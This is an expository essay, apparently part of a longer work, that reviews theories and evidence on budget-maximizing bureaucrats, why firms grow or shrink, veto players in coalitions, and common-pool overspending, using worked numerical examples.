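Julie Dolan's *The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat* (2002) draws on a 1996 survey that asked senior federal executives for their views on public spending. According to Government Executive (2002), a magazine for federal managers, these executives wanted more spending than the public on only two of fifteen programmes, the environment and foreign aid. On Social Security, 47% of the public wanted more spending, compared with fewer than 10% of the executives.

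This is hard to reconcile with the idea that officials always favour bigger government. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they want bigger bureaus, because an official could want lower pension payments and still want more staff. Dunleavy's distinction between the two kinds of money suggests that this combination may be common.

### Evidence from spending

Other researchers have looked for signs of budget maximization in government spending. In 1981 the economist Thomas McGuire worked out that, if Niskanen's model is right, total spending on a service should fall whenever the service becomes more expensive to provide, an implication Niskanen had missed. For example, if the cost of resurfacing a kilometre rises from 60 to 70, Niskanen's bureau cuts its output from 80 kilometres to 60, and its budget falls from 4,800 to 4,200. Demand for public services should therefore look elastic,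 meaning that a 1% rise in price reduces the quantity bought by more than 1%.

McGuire compared this prediction, and a related one about the demand for public employees, with existing estimates and concluded that neither had support. Niskanen read the evidence more favourably, especially some estimates for state and local services in the United States, but conceded that even these were inconclusive because nobody knew how elastic the voters' own demand was.

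In the road example, a perfectly obedient bureau would also cut its spending, from 2,400 to 2,100, when its cost rose from 60 to 70. Elastic demand is therefore compatible with both theories, so finding it with McGuire's test could hardly confirm budget maximization. Only inelastic demand would count clearly against Niskanen's theory.

Studies of government growth have a similar problem. *Bureaucrats and Budgetary Outcomes* (Kiewiet 1991), a review of the quantitative research, cites a 1977 estimate by the economist Thomas Borcherding. He used changes in income, wealth and population to predict how much more government people would want, and concluded that greater public demand explained only about half of the public sector's growth. Ambitious bureaus may account for some of the rest, but so may politicians, interest groups or errors in the estimate.

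Niskanen also noted that in the 1980s, real spending per pupil in American public schools rose by 40% without improving graduation rates or pupils' achievement. Real defence spending rose by 60% without much improvement in the readiness of the forces. These figures suggest waste, but he admitted he couldn't tell how much of it was due to officials and how much to politicians.

If bureaus successfully hide their costs, outsiders have trouble measuring how much they hide. Niskanen also acknowledged that concealed waste is by its nature unknown, and that waste that has gone on openly for years probably serves some political purpose. Bureaus plausibly know more about their costs than their sponsors do, and few people on either side of the debate deny it. But the studies described here don't measure how much bureaus gain from this advantage.

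Romer and Rosenthal's work on school districts in Oregon and New York gives much better evidence that a weak sponsor matters. Local school boards proposed budgets that voters could only accept or reject. If voters rejected one, the district received a fallback budget. Niskanen reports that spending per pupil was usually higher than the typical voter wanted. Where the fallback budget was already higher than voters wanted, spending stayed close to the fallback. Where the fallback was too small to keep the schools open, spending per pupil was about 15% higher than where it was large enough.

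This pattern closely matches the theory of all-or-nothing offers, and Niskanen called it probably the strongest evidence for his general approach. Districts with tiny fallback budgets may have differed in other ways, however. Miller and Moe add that voters are an unusually passive sponsor and the school board is an elected body rather than a bureau. The studies therefore support the claim that whoever makes an all-or-nothing offer can get more money, but they provide little evidence on whether appointed officials want to maximize their budgets.

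Dunleavy similarly argued that bureaus don't inevitably make the state grow, because some determined governments restrained its growth in the 1980s. Officials may still have tried to maximize their budgets and failed, but that would mean their success depends on the sponsor.

Of the three conditions, the weak sponsor therefore has the best support, while the evidence on pay and preferences counts against a general desire for larger budgets. Sponsors may be weak partly by choice. A legislator who uncovers waste receives only a small part of the savings, so few have much reason to look for it. Niskanen came to believe that committees and bureaus usually share the slack. The committee threatens closer scrutiny, and the bureau places jobs and contracts where the committee's members want them. Officials may also gain discretion when their superiors are divided. Miller and Moe likewise put most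 of the blame for oversized government on legislatures, which could change how they oversee their bureaus.

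## Do firms pursue growth for its own sake?

Slack is also central to the best-known account of the firm as a composite agent. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders and others who want different things. Contracts settle only part of their conflict, and the members continually renegotiate the rest, as Pitelis (2006) explains in *A Note on Cyert and March (1963) and Penrose (1959)*. The firm copes with inconsistent goals by attending to one at a time and accepting results that are good enough.

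Slack makes it easier for a firm to satisfy members who want different things. In Cyert and March's theory, slack is whatever the firm takes in beyond what it needs to keep its members from leaving. Suppose a furniture maker has slack of 10 million euros. The production managers want new machines, the sales staff want showrooms and the shareholders want a bigger dividend, each costing 4 million. The firm can't meet all three demands. If slack rises to 12 million, it can, even though the members still disagree about what the firm is for. They will probably ask for more next year, and a growing firm can give them more without taking anything away from anyone.

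The coalition needs a surplus, though, not necessarily a larger firm. The furniture maker could also find the extra 2 million by cutting waste, and it could spend its slack on higher wages and an easier life instead of expansion. Pitelis expects firms to use slack to calm internal conflict when their members are hostile to one another and outside competition is weak.

Growth may also favour one part of the firm over another. *Bringing Politics Back In* (Levinthal and Pham, 2024) simulates a firm whose divisions have power in proportion to the profit they bring in. The strongest divisions choose a strategy that suits them, which makes them more profitable and therefore stronger. When the divisions' goals conflict sharply, this feedback entrenches the ruling coalition and slows the firm's response to change. A division can thus gain power within the firm while the firm falls behind its rivals.

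### Four sources of pressure to grow

Edith Penrose, in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959), argued that firms expand because they always have unused resources, especially managers' time. Suppose ten managers spend a year getting a new factory to run smoothly. Once they have learned how, six can run it. The other four already draw salaries, so the firm can have them plan a second factory at almost no extra cost. Planning an expansion takes managers who know the firm from inside, and the firm can't hire such people on the open market. Penrose thought this limits how fast a firm can grow but not how large it can become. In her theory, managers seek long-run profit, so their expansion need not hurt the owners, and Pitelis notes that the theory contains no conflict inside the firm.

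William Baumol (1959) proposed that managers maximize sales, provided that profits are high enough to satisfy shareholders. Suppose the furniture maker can sell $q$ thousand tables at a price of $100 - q$ euros, and each table costs 40 euros to make. Its profit, in thousands of euros, is

$$(100 - q)q - 40q = 60q - q^2$$

Suppose a firm's profit peaks at 900 when it makes 30,000 tables. If shareholders will accept a profit of 800, a manager who cares about sales revenue makes 40,000 tables instead, which raises revenue from 2,100 to 2,400. Baumol's manager resembles Niskanen's bureau head, but has to sell to customers who can go elsewhere.

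The two kinds of manager also react differently to a rise in rent. If the rent goes up by 100, a manager who maximizes profit keeps making 30,000 tables, since that is still the most profitable output. The manager who maximizes sales has to cut output from 40,000 to 30,000 to keep profit at 800.

Robin Marris (1964) thought that managers want fast growth and that mainly the fear of a takeover restrains them. Expanding beyond the profitable level lowers the share price, which makes the firm a bargain for a raider who would run it for the shareholders. Suppose a firm would be worth 130 million euros if its managers served the shareholders, and a takeover costs a raider 20 million on top of the price of the shares. The managers are then safe as long as the firm's market value stays above 110 million. If a new law raises the cost of a takeover to 40 million, they can let the value fall to 90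 million, so we would expect them to expand more.

Michael Jensen (1986) described a conflict over free cash flow, the cash left after a firm has funded every project that returns more than its cost of capital. Shareholders would like this money paid out, but managers prefer to keep it because a payout shrinks the resources they control and may force them to ask investors for money later. Jensen therefore expected the most waste in mature industries with plenty of cash and few good projects. His main example was the oil industry around 1980, where cash-rich companies kept exploring for oil at a loss. He recommended debt to limit this waste, because a firm can end up in bankruptcy court for failing to pay interest but not for skipping a dividend.

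A cash windfall would help distinguish these theories. In Jensen's theory, managers would spend it even if they had no good projects. In Baumol's, they would use it to cover the lower profit on extra sales. In Penrose's, the firm would grow no faster if its managers were already busy.

### What executives gain from a larger firm

Large firms pay their chief executives more. A common estimate is that pay rises by about 0.3% for each 1% of extra size, so a firm ten times as large pays about twice as much. Large firms may hire more capable people, so this doesn't show that an executive can get a raise by expanding the firm.

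Bebchuk and Grinstein (2005), in *Firm Expansion and CEO Pay*, examined whether chief executives' decisions to expand their firms were followed by higher pay. They compared executives by how much they had increased the number of shares outstanding over the previous three years. After allowing for past stock performance, the top quarter earned a third more than the bottom quarter. Pay also rose with past stock returns, but only with the part of the returns that the firm had not paid out as dividends. When firms shrank, pay did not fall. Executives therefore seem to gain from expansion and lose little if the firm later shrinks. The study can't rule out that boards reward expansion because it is good for the firm or because it makes the job harder.

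Pay may not be the main reason executives make acquisitions. Chicago Booth's *Building an Empire* describes research by Christopher Avery, Judith Chevalier and Scott Schaefer, which found that executives who had made acquisitions were more likely to receive seats on other companies' boards. The researchers concluded that these seats, rather than higher pay, were the big benefit to executives.

Buyers' shareholders often lose money on the largest deals. Sara Moeller, Frederik Schlingemann and René Stulz studied about 12,000 acquisitions by American public companies between 1980 and 2001, measuring how far each buyer's share price moved relative to the market when it announced the deal. Buyers gained 1.1% on average, but their average dollar loss was $25 million because large buyers tended to lose. From 1998 to 2001, buyers' shareholders lost 12 cents for every dollar spent on acquisitions.

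Such losses are consistent with empire building, meaning expansion that serves managers at the owners' expense, but also with overconfidence in managers who sincerely believe they have found a bargain. An earlier study by Wilbur Lewellen, Claudio Loderer and Ahron Rosenfeld is more direct evidence of self-interest. They found the worst returns where the buyer's managers owned little of their own firm.

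### Managers who prefer a quiet life

Studies of acquisitions leave out managers who never acquire another company. In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) looked at what ordinary managers do when they have less to fear from a takeover, which is almost exactly the case Marris's theory describes.

Between 1985 and 1991, thirty American states passed business combination laws. If a raider buys a large stake in a firm without the board's approval, these laws typically bar the raider for three to five years from merging with the firm or selling its assets. Since many raiders planned to pay for a takeover by selling assets, the laws made hostile takeovers harder to finance.

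Each law applies to firms incorporated in the state that passed it, wherever their plants are. Bertrand and Mullainathan could therefore compare two plants in New York, one owned by a firm incorporated in Delaware and the other by a firm incorporated in California. Both plants face the same local economy, but only the Delaware firm gains protection when Delaware passes its law. The data cover manufacturing plants from 1976 to 1995, with about 224,000 plant-year observations.

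| | Typical level | Estimated change after a law |
|---|---|---|
| Plants a firm opens or buys, per year | about 6.5% | down 1.9 points |
| Plants a firm closes or sells, per year | about 9% | down 2.5 points |
| Production workers' hourly wages | $7.60 | up about 1% |
| White-collar wages in head offices and similar units | not given | up about 4% |

Protected managers closed fewer plants, but they also opened fewer. They built fewer new plants as well as buying fewer, so a general decline in takeovers can't explain the whole fall in openings. Neither spending on existing plants nor firm size changed noticeably, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out growth of a few percent in firms' capital. Productivity and profitability fell.

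Bertrand and Mullainathan conclude that many managers want to avoid difficult work. Closing a plant means layoffs and angry unions, while opening one means finding a good project and perhaps upsetting the balance between managers. The only sign of empire building was in head offices and similar units, where employment rose by roughly 8% to 11%. These results fit Cyert and March fairly well, because when outside pressure eased, managers seem to have used the extra slack for wages, colleagues and peace inside the coalition.

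This finding fits less well with *Power and Organization Life Cycles* (Mintzberg, 1984). Mintzberg expected administrators free from organized outside influence to pursue their organization's growth, because they benefit from it. The protected managers had more of that freedom but did not use it to build larger firms.

Several other studies support the quiet-life account. If managers overinvest because they enjoy running a big firm, a larger financial stake in its performance should make them invest less. *Empire-Builders and Shirkers* (Aggarwal and Samwick, 1999) found that investment rises with that stake, which suggests that managers find investment a burden. *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?* (Giroud and Mueller, 2009) found that the takeover laws raised wages and overheads only in industries with weak competition. In *Private Control Benefits and Corporate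 Performance and Policies* (Chen and Huang, 2023), chief executives who got more personal benefit from control made fewer risky investments, held more cash and paid employees more. Jensen would also have expected them to hold on to cash, but to spend it on expansion.

Bianchi and Luomaranta (2025), in *Agency costs in small firms*, used data on all limited liability firms in Finland and found that productivity rose substantially when the chief executive became the majority owner, most likely because owners work harder. This again suggests that managers without much ownership are inclined to work less hard, though it provides little evidence about expansion.

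The takeover laws provide weaker evidence for these conclusions than they once seemed to. Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, counted at least 78 later studies that used such laws, and argue that a law's effect depends on the other laws in force, court rulings and the firm's existing defences. Lawyers had long objected that firms could already block raiders with a "poison pill", which lets other shareholders buy new shares at a discount, diluting the raider's stake. Baker (2022), in *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much*, applied newer statistical methods and found little evidence that the laws reliably changed what firms did.

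Bertrand and Mullainathan's comparison group includes firms that had already come under a law, which can distort the estimates if a law's effect builds up over several years, as the effect on closures did. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) used AI agents to re-estimate the main claims of 324 papers, 31 of which used business combination laws, with many defensible methods. Across the claims of a positive or negative effect, for all the policies and events studied, an average of only 25% of the methods gave a statistically significant result in the published direction. This average doesn't show whether the findings of *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* hold up, and a true effect can also lose significance under a noisier method. But if the laws barely changed the threat of takeover, a failure to find empire building after them is weaker evidence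 of what managers want.

Fich, Harford and Yore (2024) argue in *The Effect of Takeover Protection in Quiet Life and Bonding Firms* that takeover protection does shareholders more good than harm in many firms, because business partners invest more in a relationship when a takeover is less likely to disrupt it. Some expansion by protected firms could therefore be good business.

### Firms that shrink on purpose

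Companies often break themselves up through spin-offs, in which they turn a division into a separate firm and give its shares to the existing shareholders. A company that wanted growth above everything would never do this. General Electric, once the standard example of a conglomerate, split into three companies in 2023 and 2024. Its shareholders still owned all three, but the parent's managers gave up control of two large businesses.

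Share buybacks also reduce the cash that managers control. Companies in the S&P 500 bought back more than $900 billion of their shares in 2024, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices. Some of this only offsets new shares issued to employees, and a profitable firm can buy back shares and still expand. Still, managers who wanted to keep all of their firms' free cash flow would be unlikely to return so much of it to shareholders.

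Firms may not buy back shares or spin off divisions willingly. According to John Coffee, whose work National Affairs' *Bossing the Corporation* summarizes, activist hedge funds have taken over the role of hostile raiders. They buy a stake, campaign for board seats and have contributed to a record number of resignations by chief executives. Jensen's theory would predict buybacks under such pressure. Buybacks and spin-offs therefore show that a drive to grow, if there is one, often gives way to other forces within the coalition. To learn whether managers ever had such a drive, we would need to look at payouts by firms that were not under pressure.

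Recent theoretical papers mostly assume that managers have a drive for growth and analyze how owners should deal with it. *Robust Capital Budgeting* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a headquarters that doesn't know how good a project is or how much its manager enjoys spending. Suppose headquarters has 100 million euros, each euro invested could return up to 1.50 in present value, and the manager may enjoy spending a euro as much as the firm values having it. If headquarters can't pay bonuses for restraint, it minimizes its worst possible regret by capping spending at about 33 million. With that cap, it could waste at most 33 million on a worthless project or miss at most 33 million of profit on an excellent one. Bonuses for restraint improve on the cap only if the manager's urge to spend is weak.

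Gregor and Michaeli (2024) model a board that must approve an empire-building chief executive's projects. They find that shareholders may deliberately pay directors in a way that leads them to approve some bad investments, because this reduces what management can extract from the firm. Some overinvestment might therefore persist even with well-designed oversight. Neither model is evidence of how common empire builders are.

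### Large firms without a drive to grow

Surviving firms can look as if they pursue growth even if none of them does. Suppose 1,024 firms start at size 100, and each year every firm grows or shrinks by 20% with equal probability. After ten years the average size is still 100, though the luckiest firm would typically have reached about 620. If the firms that end the decade below size 50 then close, about 17% of all firms disappear and the average survivor has size 114. A researcher who studied only the survivors would find average growth of 14% over the decade, all of it due to selection.

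The example assumes that a firm's expected growth rate doesn't depend on its size. This is Gibrat's law, which the French economist Robert Gibrat proposed in 1931. It shows how luck alone can produce a few giants. Early studies of large firms found the law roughly accurate, but later work with broader samples found that small firms that survive tend to grow faster than large ones. John Haltiwanger, Ron Jarmin and Javier Miranda (2013) used census records covering nearly all private employers in the United States and found that this advantage disappears when firms of the same age are compared. Small firms grow fast mainly because many of them are young. Most new firms fail or stay small, and a few grow very quickly.

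These results are evidence against the idea that large firms use their resources to grow ever faster. They don't show what managers want, because growth might still be unrelated to size if every firm tried equally hard to expand and rivals held them back.

Evidence on productivity also hints that selection matters. *Older and Slower*, a study of American firms, finds that productivity grows fastest among young firms and that nearly all of their advantage disappears after ten years. It attributes this advantage almost entirely to weak firms closing and business moving to stronger ones.

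To distinguish a drive to grow from selective survival, researchers need records that follow every firm from its founding, including those that later closed. In the example above, counting the closed firms at their final size removes the apparent growth. Any remaining growth could still come from good opportunities, so researchers also need cases where a firm had the means to expand but no good reason to.

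A 1994 study by Olivier Blanchard, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer looked at eleven companies that had received large sums from lawsuits and had few attractive investments. The money came without any improvement in the companies' business prospects, so shareholders would have wanted most of it back. Managers mostly kept it, and often spent it on acquisitions that turned out badly. Selection can't easily explain this. But eleven firms is a small sample, and companies that win big lawsuits may be unusual.

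*Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003) followed managers from one firm to the next and found that individual managers' habits explain a significant part of the differences in firms' investment and other policies. The drive to grow may therefore belong to particular subagents more than to the firm. But boards choose managers who suit their plans, so a firm that has already decided to expand may hire a manager who favors expansion.

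Selection can also affect how common the drive to grow is among the managers of large firms. If firms run by ambitious managers survive more often, such managers will become common at the top, even if most people who enter business have little desire to expand. If reckless expansion bankrupts firms, they will become rare. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would have to measure managers' desire to expand before anyone knows which firms will survive. Surveying the heads of today's largest companies can't answer this, because it leaves out the ambitious managers whose firms failed.

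## Does adding members with a veto prevent change?

An ambitious manager may need a board's approval, and an ambitious minister usually needs the consent of coalition partners. The political scientist George Tsebelis studied how such requirements limit what a political system can do. He introduced his theory in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) and developed it in his book *Veto Players* (2002).

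A veto player is a person or body that must agree before the status quo can change. Constitutions create some veto players, such as the US House, Senate and president. Elections and bargaining create others, such as the parties in a coalition government that would lose its majority if any of them left.

### What can replace the status quo

Suppose the law gives workers one week of paid holiday. Two parties govern together, and one wants four weeks while the other wants eight. Each party supports any change that brings the law closer to what it wants. The status quo is three weeks below what the first party wants, so that party will accept anything up to seven weeks, which is three weeks above what it wants. In general, a party that prefers $x$ accepts anything between the status quo $s$ and $2x - s$. The second party accepts anything up to 15 weeks, so the two can agree on any law between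 one and seven weeks. This range is the winset, the set of alternatives that could replace the status quo.

If a party that prefers two weeks joins the government, it will accept at most three, and the winset shrinks to between one and three weeks. A new partner that prefers seven weeks changes nothing, because it accepts everything that the first two both accept. Under what Tsebelis calls the absorption rule, a veto player whose preferred point lies between those of the others adds no constraint, wherever the status quo is. A partner that prefers ten weeks would also make no difference under the current law, but it isn't absorbed, because it would block a cut that the other two wanted if the law gave workers nine weeks.

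Now suppose the law gives workers five weeks, and one governing party prefers two while the other prefers eight. Nothing can pass, because the first party opposes any increase and the second opposes any cut.

Tsebelis's main variable is policy stability, the difficulty of making significant changes to the status quo. When policy positions lie on a single scale, stability depends on the distance between the two most extreme veto players, not on how many there are. Jahn (2013), in *The Veto Player Approach in Macro-Comparative Politics*, gives the example of five veto players who want to spend 31, 32, 33, 34 and 35% of national income on social programmes. The three in the middle are "absorbed", meaning that they don't make change any harder. Two veto players who wanted 20% and 40% would make change harder than these five do, because they are further apart.

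### Who makes the proposal

The winset contains every proposal that could pass, but usually only one does. In Tsebelis's terms, the agenda setter is the veto player who can make the others a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Suppose the status quo is one week of holiday and two parties prefer four and eight weeks. As agenda setter, the party that prefers four would propose four, and the party that prefers eight would propose just under seven. If a party that prefers two weeks also has a veto, neither of them can get more than three. The choice of agenda setter therefore matters less as the winset shrinks.

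*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) argues that American presidents are weaker lawmakers than people tend to think, because Congress writes the bills and the president can only sign or veto them. When President Clinton's healthcare plan reached Congress, committees considered so many contradictory changes that the plan collapsed. In parliamentary systems, the government usually controls the agenda, and parliament mostly accepts the government's proposals.

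*Constraining Ministerial Power* (Becher 2009) found evidence of this interaction between proposals and vetoes in 20 industrial democracies between 1973 and 2000. Becher studied reforms of unemployment insurance and job protection, assuming that ministers set the agenda within the cabinet. A minister's party affected the reforms only when the veto players were ideologically fairly close, and its influence declined as the ideological distance between them grew.

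### When a veto stops growth

The same reasoning applies when the scale measures how much a composite agent owns. Suppose Ana, Bo and Cem's farm has 100 hectares. Cem would like it to have 200, Bo 400 and Ana 800. They all want more land, so the farm can grow even if each of them has a veto. Cem will accept any size between 100 and 300 hectares, so Ana can get nearly 300 if she makes the proposal. A veto prevents all growth only if some owner wants no more land than the farm already has.

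Once the farm has almost 300 hectares, Cem wants to sell some of the land, but Ana and Bo refuse because they want even more. The unanimity rule, which first kept the farm smaller than Ana and Bo wanted, now keeps it larger than Cem wants.

Under majority rule, Ana and Bo could agree on a farm of almost 700 hectares without Cem. But Bo and Cem could later vote to cut it back to 400. Majority rule therefore allows more growth, but also makes that growth easier to reverse.

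The European Union's experience is consistent with the first half of this. Until the mid-1980s, its national governments normally passed laws only when they all agreed. In 1987 the Single European Act introduced qualified majority voting, which requires more than a simple majority but less than unanimity. Tsebelis notes that hundreds of pieces of legislation followed and that the single market was complete within five years. But the governments accepted the new rule partly because they wanted a single market, so some of these laws might have passed anyway.

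Tsebelis's model leaves out side payments. He acknowledges that a veto player may accept a worse policy in return for getting its way on something else, but he excludes such logrolling because it would make almost any outcome possible. Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, points out that even many veto players could easily agree if they cared about different issues. A veto may then make growth more expensive without preventing it, as when Ana paid Cem to accept the purchase of the field next door.

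Growth can also fail even when everyone wants it. An opposition party may reject an improvement because voters would give the government the credit. Ganghof represents this with a sacrifice ratio, which compares the distance from a party's ideal to the furthest new policy it will accept with the distance from its ideal to the status quo. In Tsebelis's model the ratio is one, because a party accepts any improvement.

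Suppose a minority government prefers four weeks of holiday, an opposition party with a veto prefers eight, and the law grants one. The current law is seven weeks from the opposition's ideal. If the opposition's ratio is 0.5, it will accept a law at most 3.5 weeks from its ideal, so the government has to offer at least 4.5 weeks. If its ratio is 0.1, it insists on at least 7.3 weeks, which is more than the government will accept. The law then stays at one week, although both parties want more. Rivals within a composite agent could fail to acquire land, staff or money for the same reason.

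### Tests on legislation

Laws provide the most direct test of the theory, though veto players may also affect government spending and the use of force. Tsebelis (1999), in *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, studied laws and government decrees on working time and working conditions in fifteen West European countries between 1981 and 1991. He identified 75 significant laws using the International Labour Organization's database of labour laws and an international encyclopedia of labour law. He measured the distance between veto players mainly from experts' placements of parties on a left–right scale.

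Governments with a wider ideological range passed fewer significant laws, even after Tsebelis accounted for how long each government lasted and how far it differed from its predecessor. In his book, he adds that countries with many veto players passed more laws overall, but mostly minor ones. Counting all laws would therefore have wrongly suggested that veto players make change easier.

The effect was small, however. According to Ganghof, the most diverse government passed on average about one fewer labour law than a single-party government. The result is also no longer statistically significant without four unusual governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom. Three of these lasted a very long time, so they had more time to pass laws.

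Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017) ran a much larger test in *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe*. They collected about 5,600 social, labour, economic and tax reforms in 13 countries from the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s. They relied mainly on more than 1,000 country reports, mostly by the Economist Intelligence Unit, which tells businesses about policy changes. They counted each concrete measure separately, even when a government passed several as a package, and found an average of nearly 18 a year per country.

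Across all governments, ideological range had no clear effect on the number of reforms. But in minimal winning cabinets, the predicted number of reforms fell from about 21 a year at the narrowest range to about 14 at the widest. Tsebelis's own data had shown a similar pattern, with a statistically significant effect only in minimal winning cabinets.

Governments introduced about 26% more reforms in years when the economy shrank, and also introduced more when their ideology differed more from that of recent governments. A diverse coalition in a recession might therefore pass more reforms than a united government when the economy is growing.

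Angelova and colleagues also describe several smaller tests with mixed results. A study of Ireland from 1949 to 2000 found only a marginal effect of ideological range on significant bills. Another study examined whether 17 democracies ratified 52 international labour conventions and found no support for the theory.

Like other counts of policy change, these totals don't show whether a state gained or gave up control. For example, Angelova and colleagues counted two measures in one provision of Germany's Hartz labour reforms. The first increased job subsidies for older unemployed people, and the second loosened the rules protecting their employment.

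### Which members really have a veto

In an oversized coalition, a surplus party's threat to leave may have little effect. Tsebelis still usually counts such a party as a veto player, because ignoring a partner is politically damaging and might start a crisis. The political scientist Kaare Strøm disagrees, arguing that a small surplus party often has no better option and will accept defeat to keep its ministries.

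Minority governments present the opposite problem, since they need votes from parties outside the cabinet. Tsebelis doesn't count these parties as veto players because most minority governments sit near the political centre and can find support on either side. But Luigi Curini and Francesco Zucchini's model performed considerably better when they included the opposition parties that supported these governments.

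Procedural rules can also create vetoes. In the US Senate, opponents can delay a bill indefinitely unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate, so the majority party usually needs some support from its rivals. Tsebelis uses this rule to explain David Mayhew's finding that Congress passed about as many significant laws when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency as when control was divided. The finding seems to contradict Tsebelis's theory, but it is less surprising if major bills need support from both parties in either case.

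The explanation is plausible, but it came after Mayhew published his result. Ganghof warns that researchers who can freely choose which players to count can almost always explain an outcome by vetoes. He cites a study of British pension reform, in which the government made concessions even though it supposedly faced no other veto player. The study then made the theory fit by dividing the British executive into several players.

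Some researchers think the type of veto matters more than the number of vetoes. Vicki Birchfield and Markus Crepaz distinguish collective veto players, such as coalition parties that share responsibility for one government, from competitive ones, such as separate legislative chambers that can block each other. Coalition partners have a strong reason to compromise, because they may lose office if they don't. An opposition party that controls the upper house, however, may gain if the government fails.

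In *Political and Societal Veto Players in Regulatory Reform*, Bauer, Häge and Schneider (2004) tested this distinction on telephone services in 21 industrial democracies between 1980 and 2000. In most of these countries, the state had run telephone services as a monopoly. Bauer and colleagues measured how far each country had gone in turning its telephone administration into a company, selling that company, and opening the long-distance and international call markets to competition. They then examined how often countries took a further step and how large each step was.

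Neither Tsebelis's count of veto players nor an index of collective vetoes based on parties had a significant effect. Countries with stronger federalism and upper houses, which are competitive vetoes, took steps less often, but their steps weren't clearly smaller. Countries where organized interest groups had a regular role in making policy also acted less often, but took larger steps.

These results don't necessarily contradict Angelova and colleagues, who found that divisions between coalition parties slowed reform in minimal winning cabinets. Bauer and colleagues counted veto players but did not measure the distance between them, and three parties that agree can act more easily than two that don't. The distinction between collective and competitive vetoes is also hard to apply consistently. Ganghof notes that Crepaz's measures classify an opposition party with a decisive vote as collective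 in Denmark's only chamber but as competitive in Australia's upper house, without a stated reason.

### Vetoes that protect past growth

The telephone reforms reduced state control of an industry, so the vetoes that slowed them preserved an earlier expansion of the state. The vetoes seem mostly to have delayed the reversal of that expansion. Nearly all the countries ended up with similar markets by 2000, so their level of state control in 1980 accounts for 96% of the differences in how far they moved. Bauer and colleagues caution that their scale is rough, which probably makes the countries look more alike than they were.

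Kathleen Bawn's study of German budgets, which Tsebelis describes, gives a more direct example. In 1966 the Social Democrats entered a coalition with the Christian Democrats, and spending on the Social Democrats' priorities rose significantly. In 1969 they formed a new government with the Free Democrats, who wanted to cut spending. The Social Democrats were now the senior partner, but spending on their priorities neither rose nor fell. The theory predicts this when one partner wants to spend more than the status quo and the other wants to spend less.

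Vetoes may also have helped states preserve taxes. After the United States cut its tax rates in 1986, many other countries followed. Mark Hallerberg and Scott Basinger found that single-party governments, which usually have fewer veto players, cut taxes on companies and top earners more than other governments did. But Ganghof argues that the American reform changed what parties on the left and right believed about high tax rates. His evidence suggests that their views converged so much that the number of veto players no longer mattered.

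Tsebelis also cites Robert Franzese's research on budget deficits in industrial countries. Among countries with many veto players, those with high debts, such as Italy, kept running high deficits, while those with low debts, such as Switzerland, kept running low ones. Countries with single-party governments could change course more easily. Interest payments on old debt also help keep deficits high, but they don't explain this difference.

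Daniel Treisman found a similar pattern for inflation in 87 countries during the 1970s and 1980s. Inflation tended to stay low in rich federal countries and high in developing ones. He suggests that federal institutions locked in whatever monetary policy a country already had. These findings support the general claim that vetoes preserve the status quo, however far it is from what others might consider normal, though deficits and inflation don't measure a state's power.

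### More room for officials and courts

A legislature that can't agree on a new law also can't correct the people who carry out or interpret the old one. Suppose one governing party prefers four weeks of holiday, the other prefers eight, and the law grants five. A court then interprets the law so that workers in effect get seven. The first party would like to overrule the court, but the second refuses. Judges can choose any interpretation between four and eight weeks without being overruled. If a party that prefers two weeks also gets a veto, judges can choose anything between two and eight.

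Tsebelis applies this argument to the US Supreme Court, whose rulings on school desegregation and reproductive rights were among the country's most important political changes after the Second World War. He argues that the court could make these rulings because Congress and the president find it so hard to act. But the rulings interpreted the constitution, so even a united Congress and president couldn't overturn them with an ordinary law. Tsebelis himself distinguishes courts that interpret laws from those that interpret the constitution, and counts the latter as additional veto players. These rulings are therefore weaker evidence that divisions among politicians give judges more freedom.

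Comparisons between countries and over time are more useful. Nicos Alivizatos found that the most active judges were in countries with many veto players. Susanne Lohmann found that Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, was more independent when opposing parties controlled the two houses of parliament. However, countries that distrust concentrated power may create both strong courts and many vetoes, which could partly explain Alivizatos's result. Lohmann avoids some of this problem by following one institution through periods of united and divided control.

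The argument is less certain for ordinary officials. Politicians who expect to lose control of a bureau can write detailed instructions into the law while they still agree. Terry Moe and Michael Caldwell argue that this is why American laws restrict officials more than British laws do. A British government can give its officials new orders, and the next government could easily repeal any law that restricted them. Tsebelis replies that multiple veto players can write such restrictions only if they agree on them, and that otherwise the law will be vague and officials will have more freedom. He concedes that there is more evidence about judges than about officials.

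The history of the European Union suggests that a composite agent can gain power in this way without its members deciding to expand it. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, when any government could block new laws, the European Court of Justice made its most important decisions and pushed integration forward. Jenna Bednar, John Ferejohn and Geoffrey Garrett found that the court became less active after qualified majority voting made it easier for governments to pass laws. Their finding fits Tsebelis's theory well, though the court may also have had less to do once the governments were completing the single market themselves.

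## Why would members who share one budget overspend?

Members who share a budget often approve each other's plans instead of blocking them, even when they would all be better off spending less. Economists call this a common-pool problem. Each member gets the whole benefit of their own spending but pays only part of its cost.

### Three owners and one account

Suppose Ana, Bo and Cem each want to improve their own part of the farm. Ana wants drains, Bo wants fences and Cem wants greenhouses. To its owner, an improvement of $x$ units is worth (in thousands of euros)

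$$10x - 0.5x^2$$

and every unit costs 6. An owner who had to pay the full cost would stop at 4 units, because beyond that point another unit is worth less than 6. The improvement would be worth 32 and cost 24, for a gain of 8.

Now suppose the farm pays for everything from one account, which the owners fill equally. A unit of drains then costs Ana only 2, so she keeps going until another unit is worth 2 to her, which happens at 8 units. Bo and Cem do the same. Each improvement is worth 48, but the total bill is 144, and each owner's share of it is also 48. With six owners, the results are even worse:

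| Owners sharing the cost | Units each chooses | Value to each | Cost to each | Gain to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 32 | 24 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 48 | 48 | 0 |
| 6 | 9 | 49.5 | 54 | −4.5 |

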